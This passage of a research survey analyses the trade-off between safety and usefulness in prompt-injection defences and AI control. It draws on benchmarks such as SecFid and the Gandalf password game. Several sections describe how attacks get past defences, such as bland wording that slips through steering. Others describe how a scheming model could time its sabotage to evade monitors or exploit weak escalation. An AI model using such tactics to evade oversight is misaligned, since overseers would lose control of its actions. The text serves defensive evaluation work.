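An item may be a document, a message or a single action, and a task usually involves several items. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, or about one in 18 harmless retrievals. If an agent retrieves ten harmless documents for a task and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is $1-0.943^{10}$, or 44%. In practice, most of the false alarms came from text that resembles instructions, such as technical documentation, so a software engineer would see far more of them than a travel agent.

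The response to a false alarm matters as much as how often false alarms occur. One detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested checks the result of every tool call and stops the agent if it flags anything. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports that this detector cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%. Several other defences in the same test raised benign utility, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's instructions.

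Bhowmik's own experiment found the opposite problem, a defence that interferes without visibly affecting the task score. The agent stored facts from long conversations and later answered questions about them, and nobody attacked it. One defence checked each of the ten memories the agent retrieved for a question and removed any it flagged as untrustworthy. It removed 2.2% of the memories it checked, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind audit of 50 removals found a reason for removal in the memory's content in only two cases. Yet the agent's accuracy changed by +0.6 points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8). Most of the missing memories were probably irrelevant to the question, but a user with different questions might have needed them.

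Small losses in usefulness are also hard to distinguish from noise. Another of Bhowmik's defences blocks messages that don't come from the user. It never blocked anything, because the dataset attributes every message to the user by default, but accuracy on one conversation still changed by nine points. In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik ran one defence on a different model from the baseline. Accuracy was 4.4 points lower with the defence, but the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points. Unmatched comparisons similarly exaggerate the clean-accuracy gaps of image classifiers.

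Few studies of agent security report false-positive rates. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and concluded that most published evaluations omit them. Chu gives no count, and only 18 of the papers are mainly about defences, but smaller reviews with counts support the conclusion. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found a usable false-positive rate for three of six comparable systems. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which covers defences against planted documents, lists 12 defences with no reported rate at their deployment setting. Papers on attacks often omit utility. Shahriar and colleagues found that 66 of 86 had attack success or a similar score as their headline result, and only 19 of those also reported utility under the same attack.

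### Ignoring text and handling it as data

An agent can finish its task without a false alarm and still leave something out. If a model is translating a text that contains the sentence "Ignore the other reviews", it should translate that sentence too. Attack success rate doesn't detect the omission, because it is zero whether the model translates the sentence or skips it.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a benchmark called SecFid to tell the two apart. They insert a question, which they call a probe, into the text the model has to work on. In one example the task is to list the universities in a passage that mentions two, and the probe asks which state Stanford University is in. The answer reveals which of three things the model did:

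- It executed the probe if it answers "California".
- It processed the probe as data if it lists three universities, including Stanford.
- It ignored the probe if it lists only the original two.

A probe such as "Just respond with the word injected" would not work, because a model would list the original two whether it ignored the probe or processed it.

SecFid has 1,168 examples: 310 of listing names, 307 of counting them, 278 of translation and 273 of editing. In about two-thirds, the probe comes with wording meant to make the model obey. Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of outputs that do not execute the probe, and fidelity as the share that do not ignore it. They tested 15 models in 48 configurations, running some models at several levels of reasoning (working through the problem before answering) and some with added defences.

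| Configuration | Security | Fidelity | Processed | Matched no reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Meta-SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 82.3% | 92.1% | 83.0% | 0.2% |
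| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | 94.9% | 84.6% | 75.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, highest reasoning | 84.5% | 90.1% | 46.0% | 29.8% |

The configuration with the highest fidelity, 96.5%, had 47.8% security, and those with the highest security, 99.3%, had 71.0% to 73.9% fidelity. Hermon and colleagues conclude that no configuration does well on both. But the trade-off is less severe than these extremes suggest. At its highest reasoning level, GPT-5.4 had only 4.4 points less security than the most secure configurations and at least 10 points more fidelity. Gemini 3 Flash improved on both measures when its reasoning went from minimal to low.

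The comparison between the two defences on Llama 3.1 8B is the best argument for the benchmark, because attack success rates alone would make them look about equally good. Their security differs by about one point, but the model ignored the probe much more often with DefensiveTokens. Of the 574 probes that the undefended model had executed, the model with Meta-SecAlign correctly processed 54.0% and ignored 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, it correctly processed 26.8% and ignored 60.3%.

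Fidelity counts every output that doesn't ignore the probe, even if the model didn't do the task. A refusal matches none of the reference answers, so a model that refused every request would score 100% for both security and fidelity. GPT-5.4 Mini came close to this on translation, where its fidelity was 98.2% although it processed only 21.6% of the probes. Hijacked outputs also count towards fidelity. About 38% of the undefended Llama 3.3 70B's outputs fell outside the processed, ignored and unmatched categories, presumably because the model answered the probe instead of doing the task.

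The choice of measure can reverse the result. Adding Meta-SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B lowered fidelity by 25.5 points but raised the share of probes it processed by 13.0 points. Hermon and colleagues also define a stricter rate, safe processing, which counts only outputs that process the probe without executing it. A system that refuses everything would score zero on this rate, so safe processing is a better usefulness axis than fidelity.

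The loss of fidelity results at least partly from how developers train the defences. Hermon and colleagues gave the smaller Meta-SecAlign model further training that ranked processing a probe above ignoring it, and ignoring it above executing it. On editing, which they had left out of the training, the model then processed 80.6% of probes, up from 43.2%, and still executed about 1% or fewer.

They also adapted 252 scenarios in which an agent finds the probe in the result of a tool call. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 all had 100% security, with fidelity of 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%. These three models scored higher than both undefended Llama models on security and fidelity, although the paper presents this as the same trade-off. The trade-off appears only when each Llama model is compared with and without Meta-SecAlign, which raised the larger one's security from 72.2% to 98.0%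 and lowered its fidelity from 44.0% to 31.7%. Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the user finds out about an omission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged every probe that it left out, whereas the larger Llama model with Meta-SecAlign left out 122 without acknowledging them.

Hermon and colleagues wrote SecFid's probes in advance and didn't adapt them to any defence, so its security figures are not worst cases. Meta-SecAlign, which has 99.3% security on SecFid, failed 96% of the time against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. But SecFid's figures could be too pessimistic for serious attacks, because most of its probes ask a harmless question, and a model that answers one might still refuse to send money to a stranger. Nobody has measured how adaptive attacks affect fidelity.

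### When to filter a suspicious passage

Hermon and colleagues use a small model of costs to argue that no single setting suits every deployment. A system finds a passage that is an attack with probability α. If the system processes the passage, the expected cost is $\alpha C_{\text{sec}}$, where $C_{\text{sec}}$ is the cost of a hijack. If it filters the passage out, the expected cost is $(1-\alpha)C_{\text{fid}}$, where $C_{\text{fid}}$ is the cost of losing legitimate text. Filtering is cheaper when

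$$\alpha>\frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}}+C_{\text{sec}}}$$

Suppose α is 20%. For a translator of contracts, a missing clause might be nine times as bad as a hijack, so the threshold is 90% and the system should keep the passage. For an agent that makes payments, a hijack might be 99 times as bad as a missing sentence, so the threshold is 1% and the system should filter out the same passage.

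The argument is sound but simple, and the hard part is estimating α. An attacker who knows the threshold will try to write text that looks just safe enough to pass. Real systems also have options between processing and filtering, such as asking the user, sending the passage to a human reviewer, or keeping the text but giving it no authority. Hermon and colleagues note that these options take time and effort, which neither security nor fidelity measures.

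### Three definitions of usefulness

Whether taking more time reduces usefulness depends on how usefulness is defined. Redwood Research offers two definitions besides expected utility if the model isn't scheming. One is effective speed, the developer's rate of progress compared with its rate if it ignored the risk from its own AI. The other is based on inaction risk, the danger that somebody else causes a catastrophe while the developer holds back. It defines usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes one.

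Suppose a company uses a model to write software for a ten-month project and has a competitor a year behind. The company starts checking every change before it takes effect. The model still solves 80% of a set of test tasks, but all work goes 20% slower, so the project takes 12.5 months. Assume that each month of delay takes 2% off the project's value, and that the chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe is 95% if the company finishes within a year and 85% if it doesn't.

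| Measure of usefulness | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks solved | 80% | 80% |
| Effective speed | 100% | 80% |
| Expected utility if the model isn't scheming, relative to no checks | 100% | 95% |
| Chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe | 95% | 85% |

The checks don't reduce the share of test tasks solved, but they slow the company's work, cutting its output by a fifth. The effect on inaction risk depends on the deadline. An eight-month project would take ten months and still finish within the year, so the chance would stay at 95%. Expected utility includes the delay only if someone assigns it a value. A control study that uses the share of test tasks solved in place of utility will therefore find no loss of usefulness from the checks.

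### What a usefulness axis hides

Even studies that measure the overhead of defences often leave out delay. Bhowmik reports how much extra text the defences made the model process, at most 4.5%, rather than waiting time, because the model provider's rate limits distort it. Measuring extra text is reasonable for comparing defences, but it can miss long delays. A user who has to wait for a person to approve an action may lose an hour with hardly any extra text.

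Defences also take up reviewers' time. Chu gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but has a false-positive rate of 40%, and calls it impractical. If 1% of 10,000 actions are attacks, it raises 95 true alarms and 3,960 false ones. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 135 hours. This burden may not lower the usefulness score at all if reviewers eventually approve every harmless action. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) warns that a high false-positive rate can overload analysts, and Chu notes that the quality of human review declines as the volume grows, which would lower safety too. Some studies can't estimate this burden. *PocketAgents* (2026), for example, tested defensive agents only on attacks, and names harmless traffic as the next thing to test.

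A usefulness score also covers only the tasks in the test set. Averaged over SecFid's 48 configurations, the safe-processing rate was 72.9% for listing names and 27.4% for editing, so a tester who tried only name listing would overestimate how well these systems edit documents. AgentDojo's most effective defence lets the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted data, then blocks all other tools. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. If most of a company's tasks are like that, the defence would reduce usefulness more than it does on the benchmark.

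Finally, someone has to decide whose value the usefulness axis measures. Redwood Research notes that when a developer and a person worried about safety disagree, usefulness naturally means utility by the developer's standards and safety means utility by the other person's. Users may have a third view. Suppose a translation company would lose 10 units from a hijack and counts the loss of a legitimate sentence as 1 unit because the customer bears most of the harm. By the cost formula, the company should filter any passage with more than a 9% chance of being an attack. If the customer loses 10 units from the missing sentence, counting that loss in full would raise the threshold to 50%.

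## Drawing a trade-off curve and choosing a point on it

A trade-off curve shows how much usefulness a company gives up for each increase in safety, but the company still has to choose a point on the curve.

### From settings to a curve

Suppose a monitor gives each of a model's actions a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the deployment blocks every action that scores above a threshold. The testers vary only the threshold, keeping the model, the tasks and the red team's rules the same. At each threshold, they measure usefulness under the honest policy and safety under a red-team policy. They also test an alternative to the monitor, in which a person must approve every change to a shared file.

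| Operating point | Safety measure | Usefulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monitor, threshold 0.8 | 95 | 60 |
| B | Monitor, threshold 0.6 | 85 | 90 |
| C | Monitor, threshold 0.4 | 70 | 96 |
| D | Human sign-off | 80 | 85 |

B is five points more useful and five points safer than D, so the testers discard D. B dominates D, meaning that it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. None of the remaining points, A, B and C, dominates another, and the line through them is the trade-off curve. Moving from A to B gains three points of safety for each point of usefulness lost, while moving from B to C gains only 0.4 points.

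Occasionally a defended system dominates the undefended one. *Kairos* (2026) reports a defence that lowered attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent solved 85.1% of ordinary tasks, against 82.7% without the defence. The 2.4-point gain could be chance, and *Kairos* says only that the two rates match. On a set of open-ended tasks, the defended agent solved slightly fewer than the undefended one, 51.7% against 53.3%, so both belong on that curve. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) reports a more typical case, with two variants of one defence. Against one kind of attack, the variant with the lower attack success rate solved 92.1% of ordinary tasks and the other solved 94.8%, so neither dominates.

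A coarse measure of usefulness can hide the trade-off. *ORBIT* (2026) varied the blocking threshold of a monitor on 50 harmless programming tasks. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor wrongly blocked something in 14 of them, but the agents tried another way and finished all 50 tasks at every threshold. If usefulness is measured by finished tasks, every threshold scores 100% and the safest one dominates the rest. The retries presumably took time, so some of the looser thresholds might stay on the trade-off curve if the measure also included time.

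### The likeness to a detector's ROC curve

The trade-off curve resembles the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which engineers have long drawn for detectors. An ROC curve plots the share of real attacks a detector catches against the share of harmless items it flags by mistake, as the threshold changes. If every attack the monitor misses causes the failure and every false alarm reduces usefulness by the same amount, the trade-off curve is an ROC curve flipped from left to right.

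A detector that can't tell attacks from harmless items has a straight diagonal for its ROC curve, because flagging more of one means flagging equally more of the other. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that a defence is in this position whenever an attack and a legitimate request look the same to it. Suppose an invoice asks for payment to a new account, and the request may be real or forged. If everything the defence can check is identical in both cases, it lets the payment through with the same probability $p$ in both. Then

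$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{carries out the attack}}+\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{blocks the real request}}=1$$

so at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more. The algebra is trivial. The claim that matters is the premise that some such pairs remain whatever checks a developer adds. A phone call to the supplier would separate the real invoice from the forged one, for instance, but it takes time, which is another cost to usefulness. How close a curve can get to 100 on both axes depends on how common such pairs are in the deployment, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

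The likeness to an ROC curve fails in one important respect. An engineer can collect a set of attacks once and reuse it at every threshold, because the attacks don't change when the threshold does. A scheming model may know or guess the threshold and adjust. Write $F(\pi,t)$ for the chance that policy π causes the failure at setting $t$, and $\pi_s$ for the policy that the red team developed against another setting $s$. Then

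$$\text{safety}(t)=1-\max_{\pi}F(\pi,t)\;\le\;1-F(\pi_s,t)$$

A reused policy can make a setting look safer than it is, but never less safe. Suppose the red team works only against a threshold of 0.8 and learns to write attacks that score about 0.7. When the testers lower the threshold to 0.6 and replay these attacks, the monitor blocks nearly all of them, and safety appears to be close to 100. A red team that worked against 0.6 would write attacks that score about 0.5. These would succeed less often than the 0.7 attacks did at the 0.8 threshold, but often enough to bring safety down to B's 90. The error can also favour the looser threshold. If the testers replay the 0.5 attacks at 0.8, the attacks may still succeed in only 10% of runs, and A's safety would appear to be 90 instead of 60.

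The red team therefore has to respond afresh to each setting, which multiplies the work. Testers can get more from that work by running every attack policy at every setting and keeping the lowest safety score for each setting. This also checks the results for consistency. If the threshold only determines which actions the system blocks, an attack that succeeds at a strict threshold would also succeed at a looser one. So if a strict setting scores as less safe than a looser one, that is a sign the red team missed an attack at the looser setting.

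### Between the tested points

The line from A to B passes through (90, 75), but nobody has tested a system with those scores. A threshold of 0.7 might give (90, 85) or (90, 62). The tests have established a staircase-shaped curve, on which the safest tested setting with a usefulness of at least 90 is A, with a safety of 60.

A company can still reach the straight line by choosing between A and B at random. Provost, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, uses the outer boundary of the ROC chart to build a hybrid classifier that does at least as well as the best available one under any target conditions. For control, suppose the company flips a fair coin before each run, uses A or B accordingly, and doesn't let the model find out which. Usefulness averages 90. The red team has to pick one policy for both cases, and it can't do better than a red team that knew the result of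 the coin flip, so

$$1-\max_{\pi}\tfrac12\big[F(\pi,A)+F(\pi,B)\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12(60\%)+\tfrac12(90\%)=75\%$$

The company must keep one setting for the whole run that the safety score covers. If it flipped the coin again for each task, a model that could recognise the looser setting would wait for it before attacking, and safety might fall close to A's 60.

### Weighing safety against usefulness

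Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, reduce the choice of a point to a weighted sum:

$$V=(1-\lambda)\times\text{security}+\lambda\times\text{utility},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

Their security and utility correspond to the two axes here, and a larger λ gives more weight to usefulness. The four points score as follows:

| λ | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
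| 0.1 | 63.5 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 84.5 | C |
| 0.5 | 77.5 | 87.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | B |
| 0.9 | 91.5 | 85.5 | 72.6 | 80.5 | A |

C scores highest when λ is below 0.29, B when it is between 0.29 and 0.75, and A when it is above 0.75. D never scores highest, because B is both safer and more useful. A setting may also never score highest even though no other setting dominates it. For example, a setting with a usefulness of 75 and a safety of 93 would be safer than B and more useful than C, but it would lie just below the line between B and C, which has a safety of 94 at that usefulness.

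Pfister and colleagues assume that both scores have already been converted to comparable units, and in practice most of the difficulty is in that conversion. One way to do it is through expected utility. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of being a schemer, and a catastrophe would cost $k$ times what the work is worth at full usefulness. A point of usefulness is then worth 0.95 and a point of safety $0.05k$. A is best if $k$ is below 6.3, B if it is between 6.3 and 47.5, and C if it is higher. Not deploying the model at all, which scores 0 for usefulness and 100 for safety, beats C once $k$ passes about 330. (The cost analysis in SecFid sets a filtering threshold by the same kind of reasoning.)

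A company that can't put a price on a catastrophe may prefer to set a minimum level of safety. If the minimum is 90, B is the most useful choice. Raising it to 91 leaves only C, which is 15 points less useful.

Usefulness may be a weighted sum over kinds of task. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) measures defences for agents with long-term memory separately on seven kinds of task, and lets the user choose the weights. A single curve would have hidden that the best defence depends on the user's work. If the agent mostly recalls stored facts, the best defence stops it from saving untrusted content, but if it mostly handles email, the best defence saves only what the user wrote.

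### A password game with 279,000 attacks

The weighted sum is part of D-SEC, a larger framework from Pfister and colleagues. It treats attackers and legitimate users as separate groups and scores both by session, the whole series of prompts a person sends. Security is the share of attackers who never get through, and utility is the share of user sessions that the defence never interrupts. In the model, the attackers' behaviour depends on the defence they face, as it does when a red team responds to each setting.

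The data come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Players have to enter the password, so no judge is needed to decide whether an attack worked. In October and November 2024, Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks, and randomised the order of the middle levels. They collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions. The defences ranged from one line in the chatbot's instructions to a combination of long instructions, a keyword filter and a second model that checked the answers.

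Session scores depend on how persistent the players are. A player who gives up after two prompts counts as a failed attacker, just like one who gives up after 100. Pfister and colleagues therefore also report how many prompts successful attackers sent. With GPT-4 as an open-ended chatbot, the average was 4.7 prompts against the short instructions and 33.9 against the long ones.

The scores also depend on who is attacking. In the same setting, 93% of attackers failed against the long instructions alone, but only 78% failed against the combined defence, which includes those instructions. Players reached the combined defence only after beating all the others, so its lower score probably reflects more skilful attackers rather than a weaker defence. Operating points measured against different attackers therefore can't be compared on the same chart.

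The choice of users matters as much. With GPT-4o-mini, the combined defence wrongly blocked 2.2% of ordinary requests but 32.2% of a hand-written set of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, such as one to spell something backwards for a treasure hunt. Scoring by session widens the gap. Suppose a user sends ten prompts and the system ends the session at the third block. If prompts are blocked independently at these rates, 99.9% of sessions with ordinary requests would finish without being cut off, but only 33% of those with suspicious-looking requests would.

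Some defences made answers worse while refusing very few requests. GPT-4 with the long instructions refused only 0.2% of ordinary requests, but its median answer was about 15% shorter than without a defence, and the content changed too. Length is a crude measure, since a shorter answer can be a better one, but a usefulness axis based only on refusals would have put this defence almost level with no defence.

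Pfister and colleagues also used the weighted sum to choose how to combine three of the defences. The system could block a prompt if any of them flagged it, only if all three did, or by any other rule based on their three outputs. With λ at 0.5, blocking when any defence flagged the prompt scored 0.75, blocking only when all three did scored 0.57, and the best rule scored 0.79. With λ at 0, the best rule blocked every prompt, and with λ at 1, it blocked none.

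These scores are less reliable than those from the game itself. To compare the rules on identical attacks, Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the last prompt of each session to all three defences, so no attacker had responded to the combined rules. They also found that ending a session after three blocks stops 75% of the attacks that had got past every individual defence, but no attacker had responded to that limit either. A player who knew about it would probably have sent fewer and more careful prompts.

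### A curve with uncertain ends

A more recent curve comes from Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, a study of a defence against prompt injection. While the model reads the results of its tool calls, the defence shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with obeying instructions. The dose sets how large the shift is. Russinovich measured a range of doses on 180 attacked cases from AgentDojo and on about 55 ordinary tasks. The results for the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b were:

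| Dose | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks solved, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 31.1% | 92.2% |
| 4.12 | 24.9% | 86.3% |
| 5.5 | 14.7% | 86.3% |
| 6.7 | 10.7% | 84.3% |
| 8.06 | 8.5% | 82.0% |

The dose of 5.5 dominates 4.12, because it is equally useful and safer. The dose of 3.0 is undominated, but it lies slightly below the straight line from no defence to 5.5, so no λ would select it. Neither conclusion is secure. A single task is worth about two points of usefulness, and the dose of 3.0 would reach the line if about four more attacks had failed. (Confidence intervals would show this on the chart.)

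On another open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, the curve is much steeper at its strict end. The share of ordinary tasks the model solved was 5.4 points lower at a dose of 12, 19.6 lower at 14 and 39.3 lower at 16, while attack success at those doses was 9.4%, 3.3% and 1.1%. Russinovich marks the 1.1% as a lower bound. Russinovich limited how much text the model could write per turn, and in ten of the defended runs at dose 16 this limit cut the model off while it was carrying out the attacker's instruction. Another 13 runs ended on an action that the system never executed. If all 23 attacks had succeeded, the rate would have been 13.9%, higher than at a dose of 12. The limit probably also stopped some ordinary tasks, so the true point may be both less safe and more useful than the plotted one. Russinovich treats all the attack rates on both curves as lower bounds for the same reason.

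The curve also shares a weakness of a detector's ROC curve, because the same attacks were used at every dose. An adaptive attacker, which rewrote its injections in response to the agent's behaviour, was tested only at the doses chosen for use. On gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% with no defence. Most of those successes came from the attacker's starting texts, and rewriting added only 2.8 percentage points, so adaptation seems to matter little at that dose, but its effect at other doses is unknown.

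One result suggests that the best attack changes with the dose. When an attack altered a detail of a legitimate action, such as the payee of a transfer, bland wording often got past the defence where commanding wording didn't. In 13 of 18 cases, a search over 24 wordings found at least one that worked. At a lower dose, an attacker could presumably use less bland wording and still succeed. A higher dose also isn't always safer. On a separate set of 52 such attacks, 92.3% got through at a dose of 0.5, compared with 80.8% with no defence.

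### Luck, units and crossing curves

Points on a trade-off curve tend to look better than they are, because they are selected for high measured scores, which are partly due to chance. Suppose ten settings all have a true safety of 90 and the same usefulness, and the testers measure each over 100 runs. The best of the ten will score about 94 on average, and it will be the only one left on the chart after the testers discard the settings it beats. The testers can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on one set of runs and scoring them on another.

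Russinovich gives an example of what testing on held-out data can reveal. During development, a rival version of the defence let through about half as many attacks as the version in use, 6.3% against 12.6% on one test and 3.4% against 6.8% on AgentDojo. On held-out data for the first test, the rival let through four of 24 attacks (16.7%), while the version in use let through one (4.2%). The sample is too small to prove that the rival was worse, but its apparent advantage had disappeared. By contrast, Pfister and colleagues searched all 256 possible combined rules and apparently scored the winners on the same data, which included only 60 different user prompts.

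Choosing a threshold by its benchmark score does less harm when it favors a competing method. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) compares several ways of enforcing a security policy and reports one rival method at the threshold that scored best on each benchmark. This makes the rival look better than it would in practice, so any advantage the paper's own method shows over it is more convincing.

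Points on the same chart can also be measured in different units. In one run with gpt-oss-20b, the defended agent kept 85.2% of its usefulness by the benchmark's original scoring, but 94.4% once Russinovich stopped counting unusual space and dash characters as errors. If someone added the second figure to the dose table above, where the scores are uncorrected, it would seem better than the result at every dose. The limit on text changes the results even more. Without any defence, Qwen3-30B solved 87.5% of the ordinary tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens per turn and 41.1% with a limit of 768, so "100% of undefended usefulness" means a very different level of performance under each limit. Doses aren't directly comparable across models either, because Russinovich scales them separately for each one.

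Two curves may cross even when their units match, as they do when researchers plot robust accuracy against ε. Suppose a second monitor gives the points (92, 75) and (75, 89). At a usefulness of 92, the line through the original points has a safety of only 69, so the second monitor is better. At a usefulness of 75, the line has a safety of 94, so the original monitor is better. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* summarises each curve by the area under it. Here, that would rank one monitor above the other by averaging over levels of usefulness that the company may never consider. A company that can use either monitor should plot all the points together, discard the beaten ones and choose from the rest.

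### When the curve describes what developers do

A trade-off curve shows the options available to a developer. Redwood Research describes two situations in which the curve should also predict which option the developer will choose.

A developer may agree with the people who worry about safety but have to hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. Or it may care less about the risk but be willing to give up a limited amount of usefulness, for example to keep valuable employees who might otherwise quit. If those employees choose the safety measures, they will ask for the ones that reduce risk the most for each point of usefulness lost. Either way, a developer at A that is willing to give up ten points of usefulness will move to B.

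In this model, there are two ways to make a deployment safer. Researchers can invent better safety measures, which move the whole curve outwards, or somebody can persuade the developer to move along the curve by giving up more usefulness. The model also implies that a reasonable developer will give up more usefulness for safety as it becomes more capable, because it gains less from each further advance. Redwood expects this effect to be weak in practice, because advances spread to competitors.

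The model fits poorly when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm its critics will choose the measures that please them most with the least sacrifice. Outside assessors have to focus on risks they can explain to their audience, and lawmakers have to specify in advance measures that an inspector can verify. In the example, a law might well require human sign-off because it is easy to understand and check. The company would then operate at D, although B is safer and more useful.

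A law that capped the total risk would avoid this, because each company could look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Redwood thinks such a law is unlikely to work. It expects companies to run roughly a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year, and a government that believed those figures would do something far more drastic than set a cap. If a company reported a risk below the cap, Redwood would almost certainly suspect the risk assessment.

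Redwood considers these cases plausibly more important than the ones the model fits. This is a judgement, since it offers no data on how companies have chosen their safety measures, but the mechanism is familiar from other regulated industries. For such cases, Redwood advises ranking measures by how hard it would be to get a company to adopt them. That depends on factors such as how much usefulness would be lost and how easily outsiders can understand the measure and verify that the company is using it. Redwood also favours measures that still work when a company adopts them half-heartedly. It counts this in favour of AI control, which it thinks outsiders can evaluate more reliably than alignment.

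## From a test score to the risk of a serious failure

A test gives a failure rate for the attempts the testers made. A deployment may run for months and give an adversary thousands of chances, so its overall risk also depends on how the risks from individual attempts combine.

### One policy for a whole deployment

Robust accuracy averages the worst case for each input, while a control evaluation takes the worst single policy. To see when this difference matters, suppose a model has ten tasks and can attempt sabotage in each. On each of the first nine, an attempt has a 10% chance of causing the serious failure and a 50% chance that the safeguards catch it first. On the last task, the chance of failure is 40% and the chance of being caught first is 10%. The average of the worst cases is a 13% chance of failure.

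| How failures count | The model's best plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure does separate damage, and the run continues after a detection | Attack on every task | 1.3 failures on average, or 13% per task |
| One failure is enough, and the run continues after a detection | Attack on every task | 77% chance of failure |
| One failure is enough, and a detection ends the run | Attack only on the last task | 40% chance of failure |

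The two measures agree in the first row, where the damage adds up and nothing the model does on one task affects another. If the policy can also act differently on each task, it can take the worst action every time.

If detection ends the run, a model caught attacking on one task loses the chance to attack on later ones. A model that attacked at every opportunity would succeed only 17% of the time, because the safeguards would nearly always catch it before the last task. A model that behaved well for nine tasks and then attacked would succeed 40% of the time, provided it could recognise the last task as its best chance.

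Outside attackers can also be selective and may prefer the images that are easiest to exploit, but robust accuracy gives every test image the same weight. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) simulated this selectivity by giving an altered image more weight the closer the classifier came to getting it wrong, or the more wrong it already was. At the steepest setting, an image that the classifier gets confidently wrong can count about 55 times as much as one it gets confidently right. On CIFAR-10, this weighting lowered the score of a TRADES network from 53.38% to 19.78%.

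Only the weights changed, so each image is as hard to attack as before. A steeper weighting would push the score of any imperfect classifier towards zero. So neither 19.78% nor 53.38% is the network's true robustness, but the difference between them shows how much the usual figure depends on the attacker being unable to choose a target.

### Repeated attempts and detection

When one failure is enough, small chances build up quickly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of causing the failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

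Detection can reduce this a great deal. Suppose each attempt ends in failure with probability $f$, in a detection that stops the run with probability $c$, or in neither, in which case the model tries again. The chance that failure comes first is

$$f+(1-f-c)f+(1-f-c)^2f+\dots=\frac{f}{f+c}$$

With $f$ at 1% and $c$ at 50%, this is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. The formula allows unlimited attempts, but at these rates the run is almost certainly over within ten. Lower detection rates give much less protection:

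| Chance of detection per attempt | Chance of failure within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that both rates stay constant, that attempts are independent, and that no attempt ends in both failure and detection. If the safeguards instead catch half of all attempts in time, including half of those that would have succeeded, the 2% falls to 0.005/0.505, or about 1%.

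It also assumes that a detection ends the run for every copy of the model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes a set-up where this isn't true. When the model's behaviour looks suspicious, a weaker but more trustworthy model temporarily takes its place, and nobody investigates. The main model could then make many failed attempts without anybody noticing. If each attempt still had a 1% chance of success, the risk over 100 attempts would be back at 63%.

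The 63% also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a blind spot that makes the model's attack work every time, and that the attack never works otherwise. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is then 1%, whether the model makes one attempt or a hundred. Similarly, an ordinary image classifier gives the same altered image the same label every time, so submitting that image again doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

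Some threats fit neither calculation because no single failure would cause a catastrophe. Redwood Research's *Reading List* mentions research sabotage, which takes many failures, each only weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose an honest model makes a serious error in 5% of its experiments and a saboteur in 10%. If the initial probability of sabotage is 5%, one error raises it to only about 10%, which is a weak reason to shut the model down. Because the damage adds up over many tasks, an average over tasks, such as robust accuracy, describes this threat better than the chance of a single decisive failure.

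### What a clean test record rules out

Testers have to estimate the failure rate from a limited number of runs. If they see no failures in $n$ independent runs, the highest rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs, $p$ is about 1%, so a deployment with no failures in 300 runs could still have the rate that leads to a 63% risk over 100 attempts. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

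A score is also uncertain when the test finds some failures. If 10 of 100 red-team runs end in the failure, the safety score is 90, but the 95% interval runs from about 82 to 95. The best CIFAR-10 network's 73.71% comes from 10,000 images, so its margin of error is less than one point.

These limits apply only to the policy tested. A stronger attack might succeed more often, and repeating the weaker one would not reveal that. Repeating one task 300 times is also not equivalent to running 300 tests of a deployment with thousands of different tasks.

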